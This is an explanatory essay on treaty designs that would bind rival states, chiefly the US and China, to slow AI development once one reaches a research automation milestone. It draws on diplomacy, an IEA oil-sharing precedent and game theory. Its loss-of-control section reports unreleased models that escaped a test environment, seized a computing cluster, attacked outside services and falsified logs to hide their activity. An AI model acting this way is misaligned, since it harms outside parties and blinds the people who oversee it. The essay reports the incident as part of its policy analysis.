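# Treaty clauses that bind every party when one state reaches an AI research automation milestone

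## AI research automation and the talks about restraining it

Companies that build AI systems increasingly use those systems to build the next ones. Some of the people doing this work want states to be able to slow it down by agreement. The United States and China matter most for such an agreement, and they are rivals. A treaty could require each state to slow down only when that state reaches an agreed milestone, or it could include a joint activation clause, which would require both to slow down as soon as either one reaches it. No such clause appears to be in force anywhere, and the two countries have not agreed on a milestone that could trigger one.

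### Assisting, leading and working alone

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development that people used to do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides this work roughly into software engineering, where models write the code that designs and runs experiments, and research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. Progress in engineering is easier to see because code either passes its tests or doesn't. A choice of experiment may take weeks to prove good or bad, and even then it is hard to say what a person would have chosen. IFP accordingly finds that engineering skill has grown strongly, and that the evidence on taste is less clear but changing fast.

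How much of the research AI does is a separate question from who is in charge of it. In a project to make model training cheaper, for example, AI could assist, lead under supervision or work alone. When AI assists, a researcher has the idea, asks a model for code, reads the code and runs it. When AI leads under supervision, the model proposes experiments, runs them and writes up the results, while a person approves the plan, intervenes if something goes wrong and decides whether to believe the results. When AI works alone, no person reviews the work between experiments, and people find out only afterwards what happened. The boundaries between these levels are not sharp, since someone who approves two hundred plans a day is formally supervising but may have little time to review each one.

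Recursive self-improvement is the extreme form of AI research automation, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work, and each successor builds the next. A laboratory can automate much of its work without reaching this point. If models write nearly all of its code but people still choose the direction and judge the results, the pace of research still depends on people.

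Nobody knows when AI research will be fully automated. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that it will happen by 2028, according to IFP. A simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Both companies have made automation an explicit goal, so their leaders' estimates are partly statements of intent. But there is little dispute that automation is increasing, and IFP notes that each recent generation of models has taken over more research tasks that people used to do.

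### Why restraint might wait for a milestone

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable systems, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In the debate that followed, pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. The signatories claimed that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that creating the option to pace development is a good way to address those risks.

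It also contains very little argument, as IFP complains. In its own review, IFP finds empirical support, though with a lot of uncertainty, for the claim that automation is near. It treats the claims about risk and pacing as qualitative arguments that it cannot rule out. This summary of the evidence seems about right, and it means the case for a treaty rests on fears that are plausible but hard to measure.

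Of the feared outcomes, loss of control has the closest precedent. Companies test models before release and monitor them in use, and both take time. If automated research improved models much faster than a company could improve its monitoring, a model inclined to harmful action would be both more capable and less well monitored. IFP adds a worse case, in which such a model has full control over developing its successors. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that take actions on their own, such as running programs) took part and falsified logs to hide their activity. The incident shows that control is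 already imperfect, but the claim that automating research makes it worse remains an inference from the shortage of time for testing and monitoring.

A sudden military advantage worries governments for a different reason. In some fields, attack may advance faster than defence, because nobody can prepare a countermeasure before the new capability is in use. IFP names cyber operations and biology as the likely fields. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was a marked jump in cyber capability, and in IFP's most concerning scenario, jumps at least that large happen every week or every day. A state could then have means of attack that its rival had no defence against, and the rival would have to assume this when planning, whether or not it was true.

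Automating AI research could also concentrate power. A company that does so may keep its strongest models for internal use, widening the gap between those models and the ones available to everyone else. IFP says this could bring economic power and advantages in cyber operations and persuasion, but calls these risks speculative. The same gap could open between a government that has access to such a company and governments that don't.

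The main doubt is that automation may not speed progress much, because research needs computing power as well as researchers. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five spent on thinking and coding and five on waiting for training runs to finish. AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would cut the project to five weeks, and any further gain would require shorter training runs, which automated researchers could also work on. IFP allows that full automation might only keep the present trend going. It also mentions that data could run short, or that gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that the Mythos models set a new, higher trendline, but independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research organisation, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

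Restraint today would delay medicines and economic growth to protect against a danger that, on current evidence, may not come. IFP therefore proposes to make pacing conditional. Policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, incentives would move its computing power and staff away from those activities, either to spreading existing AI or to research that makes further automation safer. The proposal is for US policy and uses incentives instead of prohibitions, but a treaty with a milestone has the same structure, because nobody has to hold back until someone reaches the agreed point.

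IFP hopes that concrete thresholds would let people with different forecasts accept the same text. This works well for only some sceptics. A government that thinks AI will never do research alone can sign a limit that begins at that point, because it expects the limit never to apply. A government that expects automation but no acceleration from it would see no purpose in that limit, and would probably want a milestone defined by the speed of progress instead.

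Waiting also carries risks. IFP asks how long policymakers would have to decide if capabilities keep growing exponentially, and warns that a public frightened by a visible failure might demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. Even if a state can delay restraint, it needs to start preparing for it now.

Most of that preparation concerns verification, which is how the parties to a treaty check on one another. Under a treaty with a milestone, the states' obligation to limit their AI development begins only when a trigger occurs, in this case a state crossing the milestone. The parties therefore have to verify first that a state has crossed it, and later that every state is keeping to the limit. The tools for this are immature. IFP's recommendations include a consortium to prototype them, hardware testbeds, building one fully verifiable data centre, and ways for US intelligence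 agencies to monitor computing power without the other side's help.

### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Under Donald Trump, the two sides agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former US officials argued that talks would serve US interests by giving Washington some insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. By mid-September the two sides had signed nothing on AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

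An initial session took place that month as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the leaders made the arrangement more formal. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and a separate channel for communication about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), also includes the dialogue and the incident channel but uses the ordinary term, AI.

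Of the two, the incident channel is closer to a treaty trigger, because an event in one country would lead its government to notify the other. But the governments did not define the event. According to InfoCom's Greek report, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement gave no starting date, no list of incidents that would justify using the channel and no account of what information each side would share. Analysts who spoke to VOA had different events in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic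 rules requiring the big companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

An incident is easier to notice because it usually has a victim who can complain. A laboratory that hands its research over to AI systems harms nobody outside it at that moment, and outsiders may not notice the change.

The two governments also differed in what they would consider. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump had already ruled out slowing down. At the end of Xi's visit he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave the American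 lead as his reason, and said that a country in front does not open its work to the other side. A joint activation clause is meant to reassure a state that fears being held back alone, so it does not address Trump's objection to being held back at all.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a modest agenda for the United States and China in a November speech. Besides the incident channel, he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his remarks.

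Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but its standing is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. The same article raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.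 Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding concerns only the use of AI in war, so a state could honour it while automating all of its AI research.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced something that sounded broader, saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the race, and reports that he gave no content, timetable or method. According to VOA, he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The two positions are compatible if "guardrails" means measures like the shared testing practice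 and warning line Bessent had listed, but hard to reconcile if it means a limit on development. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place in some other form.

The administration's later activity has been domestic. On 3 December its AI task force met companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the resulting deadlines: an external auditor and an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps might eventually produce records that a treaty inspector could use, but they don't limit how much research a company may hand to its models.

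There is no agreed milestone. The September and November announcements name no level of AI research automation and commit neither government to limiting development at any level. Concern about such automation also extends to China, whose AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names self-improvement as a risk. IFP recommends using the existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is less hopeful. VOA reports his view that September's limited results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows.

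## What a joint activation clause says

Suppose the United States and China had signed a treaty with a joint activation clause, and a Chinese company reached the milestone first. American companies would have to slow down on the same day as Chinese ones, even if no American company was close to the milestone. To write such a clause, negotiators have to settle who can trigger it, who reports that the milestone has been reached, what every party must then do, how soon and for how long, and how to treat states that never signed.

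### The parts of the clause

The milestone might be AI systems running a laboratory's experiments for a month with no person reviewing the work. Most published proposals use a stand-in that is easier to check: training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. But training compute measures the size of a model, and a laboratory could hand its research over to AI systems without training a bigger one.

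Companies do most frontier AI research, so a clause that counted only government projects would miss most of it. One model for the wording is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a ban on superintelligence. The draft requires each party to refrain from prohibited training and to stop any entity within its jurisdiction from doing it. Scholefield and her co-authors propose covering military as well as civilian models, with no exemption for an international research institute.

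Projects abroad are harder to assign to a state. IFP reports a White House claim that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it used through a cloud service. A clause could count such a project against the state where the computers are, the state where the owners are, or both. Counting it against both leaves fewer gaps and adds little difficulty under joint activation. Every party faces the same obligations, so the parties only need to establish that the project belongs to at least one of them. The clause should also apply based on what a project does, regardless of how it got its model, because IFP thinks well-resourced states can already steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

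Under the simplest notice rule, each party declares when it has reached the milestone. That leaves activation to a state that would have to stop its own work, so a clause would probably let other parties report it too. A party could then make a false report to stop a rival. Joint activation makes this less attractive than other designs do, because a successful accuser also has to stop, but a state that is behind and has little frontier research to give up might still think it worthwhile. A neutral secretariat could check the report before the clause takes effect. The governments could send notices through the incident channel they announced in September, though Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks even incident reports would probably need dedicated technical staff.

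Once the clause activates, it might require the parties to freeze at their present levels, stay under a common ceiling, or limit how fast they advance. The choice matters a great deal when one state is ahead, but the trigger works the same way in each case.

The draft treaty gives parties 120 days to find their larger clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. That is a long time if automated research is accelerating by the month, so the parties would need that inventory before any state reached the milestone. In an emergency, the draft lets the director-general of the treaty's agency change the compute thresholds at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. A joint activation clause could work the same way, with restrictions taking effect immediately and a vote held afterwards.

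Whether the restraint continues then depends heavily on the voting rule. The council in that draft has fifteen members and decides most matters by majority. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has published another version. Its *Summary* describes a council that begins with only the United States and China and acts by unanimous consensus. If a treaty combined the thirty-day rule with the two-member council, either state could end the restraint after a month by refusing to renew it.

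*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains that most proposals envisage an end to the obligations, because broad restrictions also give up AI's benefits. A fixed term with renewal would allow for this, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) warns that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a party that cheats in secret can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the others less time to notice and respond. Renewing the old terms unchanged would therefore give less protection each time. The parties might need to tighten inspections at every renewal or limit the growth of computing power.

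A joint activation clause does not bind states outside the treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. If China paused too, they estimate that the next closest actor would overtake both countries, probably within a couple of years. The draft treaty denies non-parties access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that signatories would press other states to join, and that every state able to host frontier development would likely do so eventually.

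A state outside the treaty may cross the milestone first. If that activates the clause, the parties must restrain themselves while the outsider carries on. If it doesn't, the parties may race ahead under a treaty meant to prevent racing. Perhaps the best a clause can do is treat an outsider's crossing as grounds for an urgent meeting, without imposing automatic obligations.

### An illustrative clause and its first 60 days

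The clause below is an illustration, invented to show how the parts fit together. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are placeholders.

> (1) A project crosses the milestone when, for 30 consecutive days, AI systems choose and carry out its AI research experiments and no person reviews them. (2) A project belongs to a Party if that Party's government runs it, if its computers are on that Party's territory, or if that Party's companies or citizens control it. (3) A Party shall notify all other Parties within 3 days of learning that one of its projects has crossed the milestone. Any Party may ask the Secretariat to find that another Party's project has crossed it, and the Secretariat shall answer within 21 days. (4) Seven days after a notice or a positive finding, every Party shall halt all training runs above the size in Annex A, whether or not its own projects have crossed the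 milestone. (5) Every Party shall admit inspectors to its declared data centres within 14 days of the halt. (6) The Parties shall meet within 50 days of the halt to review the limits. The limits lapse after 180 days unless all Parties renew them. (7) No Party shall supply AI chips, model weights or computing services to a project outside the treaty that exceeds the limits.

Suppose a company in State A has let its models run its research for a month, and A's government finds out on day 0. It has until day 3 to notify State B. If it takes all three days, both governments must halt their companies' large training runs on day 10. The halt applies to B's best laboratory even though people there still approve every experiment. Inspectors reach the declared data centres by day 24, so for up to two weeks each government must rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other has complied. The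 parties meet by day 60, which is 50 days into the 180-day halt.

If A's government keeps quiet and B asks for a finding on day 0, the Secretariat may take until day 21 to issue one. The halt then begins on day 28, and inspectors arrive by day 42. By day 60 the halt has lasted 32 days instead of 50. If the Secretariat finds no crossing, there is no halt.

Under this timetable, even if A declares that it has reached the milestone, its models will have worked unreviewed for about 40 days by the time the halt begins. A shorter qualifying period would reduce that time, but if it were too short, a laboratory might cross the milestone just because its staff were on holiday.

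The halt also allows the automation itself to continue. A's models may keep choosing and running experiments below the size in Annex A, but they may not be used to build a much larger successor. Negotiators who feared the unreviewed research itself would need a different paragraph 4, perhaps one that requires a person to approve each experiment. They could keep the same trigger, since the milestone and the obligations are separate choices.

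### Other designs for the trigger

Negotiators could attach the same limits to a different trigger. Under a self-binding trigger, the limits would apply to each state only when that state crossed the milestone. The limits could also start only after all the parties had crossed, so that no state had to slow down while a rival was still free to catch up. Or the treaty could drop the milestone and start the limits on a fixed date or when it came into force.

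The designs differ most when the parties would reach the milestone at very different times. In the table, State A reaches it in January, and State B would reach it in September if nothing held it back.

| Design | State A must hold back from | State B must hold back from |
|---|---|---|
| Joint activation clause | January | January |
| Self-binding trigger | January | September |
| Trigger that waits for all parties | September | September |
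| Fixed date, or at once | The agreed date | The agreed date |

Under the self-binding trigger, A holds back alone for eight months while B catches up. If the limits start only once every party has crossed the milestone, A is unrestricted for those eight months, and if B never crosses, the limits never start. A joint activation clause avoids both problems by binding both states when A crosses, but B has to accept limits eight months before it reaches the level that the treaty treats as dangerous. With a fixed date, there is no crossing to detect or dispute, but the parties must guess in advance when restraint will be worthwhile, and they agree on this much less than they might agree on a level of automation.

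Joint activation and the self-binding trigger give the same result if both states reach the milestone in the same week, so the choice between them matters only when one state is ahead.

### Where the published proposals fall

No published treaty draft appears to contain a clause that starts the same obligations for every party when one state reaches a research automation milestone. Searches of research preprints, the web and news coverage found conditional treaties, pauses and thresholds, but none that works this way.

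The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a convention to govern what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological development. A panel of experts would decide when the period had begun, guided by technical benchmarks and by investment and economic data. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month from that point and to host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well.

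MacAskill's trigger depends on the state of the world, so it could go off whichever country was ahead. But only the United States is obliged to pause, while other countries get a reward for joining. MacAskill thinks this is feasible because he expects the front-runner to be more than a month ahead, so it could pause for a month and still be first. The lead would have to last, though, because the design doesn't oblige the follower to stop. He also suggests that states could agree to the pause in advance and have it start as soon as the threshold was crossed, which would be joint activation if several states signed up.

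Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a conditional AI safety treaty. It would require audits from the start for any model above a compute threshold, in every member state. If national AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The pause would apply only to that model, so a rival laboratory could continue until its own model failed. This is a self-binding trigger applied to a model instead of a state.

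The essay *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* recommends such a treaty as a solution to each country's fear that regulating itself would help the other. Common audits would ease that fear, but a pause that stops only the developer whose model failed would not ease it much.

IFP's conditional version of pacing also resembles a soft self-binding trigger, because it applies incentives only to the company that exceeds a threshold. IFP wants early measures to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries, and a treaty based on that principle would tend towards joint activation. But IFP's recommendation for the talks with China contains no trigger.

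MIRI's agreement would take effect without waiting for a milestone. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The limit would apply immediately, since they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use when they wrote, was at about four times the prohibited level. They also want the halt to come before AI systems can automate AI research, so by their standard a clause that waits for automation activates too late. The annotated draft treaty also objects to any plan that only keeps a later halt available, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer in time. PauseAI, a campaign group, likewise wants its global pause to come through a treaty signed by every UN member.

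Two provisions are closer to joint activation than the overall designs they belong to. One is in the annotated draft, under which the international agency monitors medium-sized training runs. If the agency sees worrying capabilities in one, it may pause that run or a whole "class of training runs". A discovery in one country could stop similar work in all of them, but only if the agency chose to act.

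The other provision comes from a scheme for companies, which Scholefield and colleagues include in their review. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, suggests that a developer should pause if its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should pause related work once they hear of it. This is nearly the same as joint activation, but the parties are companies and the trigger is any dangerous capability, not AI research automation specifically. States would have to turn the scheme into law and find a way to check each other's compliance.

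### An oil treaty with a shared trigger

A treaty on oil supplies has had a trigger with almost the same structure since 1974. After the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974, a group of industrial countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) to carry out an International Energy Program. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the amended text of the treaty, requires each member to keep a programme ready for cutting oil demand and to hold emergency reserves, at first enough for 60 days without net oil imports and later for 90.

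The treaty has two main triggers. If the group as a whole loses oil supplies equal to at least 7 percent of its normal consumption, every member must cut its own consumption by 7 percent, and the members share the available oil. If a single member's loss would cut its consumption by more than 7 percent, that member absorbs the first 7 percent and the others supply oil to cover the rest.

The single-member rule is joint activation in the sense used here, since one party reaches an agreed threshold and the others acquire obligations at once. Oil importers had a reason to declare early, and perhaps to exaggerate, because a member that reports a shortage receives oil. A leader in AI has a reason to wait, because declaring a milestone limits its own work. The group rule doesn't fit the definition, because no single party's situation triggers it. One member could lose a fifth of its oil without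 activating the rule if supplies to the others held up. The AI equivalent would be a milestone for the combined research of all the parties.

Even allies bound by the same rules did not benefit equally. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in 1981 that the United States would have to divert oil imports to other members in most disruptions, but would gain in a case like the 1973 embargo, when it was itself a target. GAO also found data errors and a misleading picture of emergency stocks, and doubted whether the system would work.

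Activation was meant to be hard to stop. The executive director makes the "findings" that trigger sharing, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role*. Committees of member governments then review the finding within days. The measures go ahead unless the governing board rejects or changes them by a special majority, with votes weighted partly by oil consumption, so no single government can veto them. A government that wanted to prevent activation would do better to dispute the data before the director makes a finding.

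If the United States and China copied this rule, activation would stand unless both agreed to cancel it. This would make activation much harder to block than under a council that can act only when both agree.

In practice the members did not rely on the formal trigger. According to an IEA fact sheet, the largest disruption up to 2005 came with the Iranian revolution of 1978 and 1979, when the gross loss reached about 5.6 million barrels a day and lasted six months. Extra production elsewhere made the members' actual loss smaller. Sweden was reportedly the first member to request activation under the trigger for a single member's shortage, in 1979, but the agency did not start the sharing system.

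According to the IEA's official history (1994), the members adopted a flexible system called Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures after the disruption of 1979 to 1981, and used essentially that approach in the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In October, the Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) complained that the agency still saw no shortage worth acting on, and called the 7 percent trigger arbitrary and too loosely measured. The members did not agree on their contingency plan until 11 January 1991.

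In later practice, according to IEA (2011), staff assess how a disruption affects the market, and the executive director then consults the governing board. This lets members respond to shortages far below 7 percent. In 2011, after the war in Libya had kept an estimated 132 million barrels off the market, twelve members made about 60 million barrels available. Clayton (2012) counts this as only the third such action in the agency's history. Members still look for a physical shortage. High prices alone do not trigger a response because prices can rise for other reasons, as the Australian Institute of Petroleum's *Oil Supply Emergencies and the IEA Response System* explains.

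Discretion suited the oil importers because they were mostly allies who wanted the same thing, and a late decision hurt their finances more than their security. The United States and China, as rivals in AI, would have less reason to trust a consultation, because either could prolong it while its own laboratories kept working. An automatic trigger exists to prevent that delay. But the oil record suggests that such triggers may not last long once governments find them inconvenient, and the United States and China would find theirs inconvenient sooner.

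The oil treaty also needed supporting domestic law. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program*, a rule directing American oil to other members can take effect only after the treaty's allocation system has been activated. An AI treaty could use the same link, so that a government gained the power to halt a company's training runs only on activation. Such powers can lapse, however. GAO warned in a later report that the authority for American participation in oil sharing would expire on 30 June 1985 unless Congress extended it. If a similar lapse coincided with activation of an AI treaty, the United States would be obliged to its rival to halt training runs but would have no legal power to do so.

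## The fear of being bound first

A government may believe that automated AI research is dangerous and still refuse to limit it, because it expects the other government to carry on. The case for a joint activation clause starts from this fear:

1. Each state would accept restraint if its rival accepted it too.
2. Each state holds out because it fears being the only one to stop.
3. A joint activation clause starts every party's obligations at the same moment.
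4. So no state has to stop alone, and the fear no longer stands in the way of an agreement.

The opening premise could mean that a state would rather have both sides stop than have both race, or that it would rather stop than pull ahead once its rival has stopped. The first does not imply the second, because a government can sincerely want both sides to stop and still keep racing after the other has stopped.

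### Two payoff tables

Suppose that when the milestone arrives, two states must each choose whether to stop, which means keeping to the clause's limits, or to race. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the state choosing.

| The state's choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. If the state thinks its rival will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Stopping is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is one half or more. If *p* is 60 percent, stopping is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, but if *p* falls to 40 percent, stopping is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. Both states want the outcome worth 3, but each will get 1 if both think the other is more likely to race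 than to stop.

A joint activation clause can help by giving each government a reason to raise its estimate of how likely its rival is to comply. Both have signed the same text and know which event starts the halt, whereas without the clause each would have to guess whether and when the other would stop. Once each expects the other to comply, neither gains by cheating, since racing alone is worth only 2.

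Now raise the value of racing alone from 2 to 4.

| The state's choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival stops with probability *p*, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and stopping is worth 3*p*, so racing is better by one point whatever the value of *p*. Both states still prefer stopping together to racing together, so both might sign the treaty in good faith, but on the day it activates, each would do better by continuing to race. Starting the obligations at the same time doesn't remove this incentive, because each state would do better by racing even if it were certain that the rival would stop.

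Enforcement could remove the incentive to cheat. With a penalty of more than one point for cheating, stopping is the better reply to a rival that stops. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than two points. A large enough penalty puts the states back in an assurance game, where a shared starting date is useful again.

The change from one game to the other is gradual. If racing alone is worth 2.5, a state should stop only when it is at least about 67 percent confident that its rival will stop too. If racing alone is worth 2.9, the state needs to be about 91 percent confident.

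### How the level of danger changes the game

A state that races alone is exposed to any disaster it causes. Suppose that stopping together is worth 3, and that racing alone is worth 4 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if there is a disaster. Racing alone is then worth 3.6 on average if the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and 2 if it is 50 percent. Racing alone and stopping together are worth the same at 25 percent, so a government whose rival stopped would stop too only if it put the chance of disaster higher than that.

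*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a more detailed model to compare three competing laboratories with the same laboratories under a common rule. The benefit of the rule depends heavily on the estimated probability of catastrophe at full speed. The main case uses an estimate of 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and coordination lowers that probability by 69 percentage points. If the estimate is 25 percent, the reduction is 21 points.

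Many researchers would put the danger even lower. The surveys cited in the same paper have medians of 5 to 10 percent. In the paper's model, if the danger is below about 11.8 percent, no assumed strength of competition between the laboratories can support the racing pace. The comparison is rough because the forecasts and surveys don't all measure the same event. But a government that accepts the survey medians has much less reason to stop than one that accepts 75 percent.

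The two governments may also disagree, with one fearing disaster and the other mainly seeing a prize. The clause then needs enforcement against only the second, but neither government may be sure which one that is.

Public statements give some idea of which game each party is playing. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their stated preferences are those of an assurance game. Trump's refusal to slow down while America leads looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, or like a belief that there is little danger.

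### Stopping together and stopping first

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh start from the Davos remarks and ask why coordination is hard. In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, there is some chance per unit of time, called the hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

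If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they need no treaty. At some level of technology, the hazard outweighs the extra profit from going further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this immediately and have no reason to continue alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing only its own, goes beyond that level.

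Stopping is harder when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, two rational firms can both race until disaster, each correctly expecting the other to do the same.

The model then adds distrust by assuming that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever its rival does. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational, which the paper expresses as odds. The race can now be ended in two ways, which require different amounts of trust.

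A firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows, but this makes sense only if the rival is likely to be rational and will find out soon. Alternatively, both firms can agree to stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to keep racing past that date until it sees that the other has stopped. Waiting protects a firm from stopping alone while an irrational rival keeps racing, but it puts both firms in more danger if the rival is rational.

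The paper's worked example has the same order of outcomes as the assurance game. Measured against current profits, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever beside a stopped rival about 1.7, racing together forever about 1.2, and stopping beside a rival that never stops about 0.7. The paper's formulas then give the following minimum levels of trust:

| Average delay before a rival detects a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
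|---|---|---|
| 4 units of time | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 units | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| Half a unit | 18.5% | 7.9% |

In the middle row, if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below 8.7 percent, nobody stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17.4 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile, which limits how often two rational firms can end up racing forever. This limit tightens with the square of the odds that the rival is rational. At even odds, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

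A joint activation clause could help most when trust is moderate. Two outcomes are possible in that range, and firms need a shared expectation about which one will happen. A treaty with a date could supply it. This is an inference, because Fudenberg and Koh don't include a treaty in their model. When trust is low, the model provides no basis for expecting a shared date to help.

The table also shows why faster detection can make firms less willing to stop. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8 percent. With an average delay of four units, that chance is enough for them to stop together, because waiting for confirmation would mean a long and dangerous extra stretch of racing. With a delay of two units, waiting adds little danger, so both firms prefer to wait and neither ever sees the other stop. At half a unit, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival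 to follow so soon that stopping first is worth the risk.

Fast detection makes a large difference only when there is also a fair amount of trust. With a detection delay of half a unit, the proven upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is 97 percent at 8 percent trust and below 1 percent at 50 percent trust.

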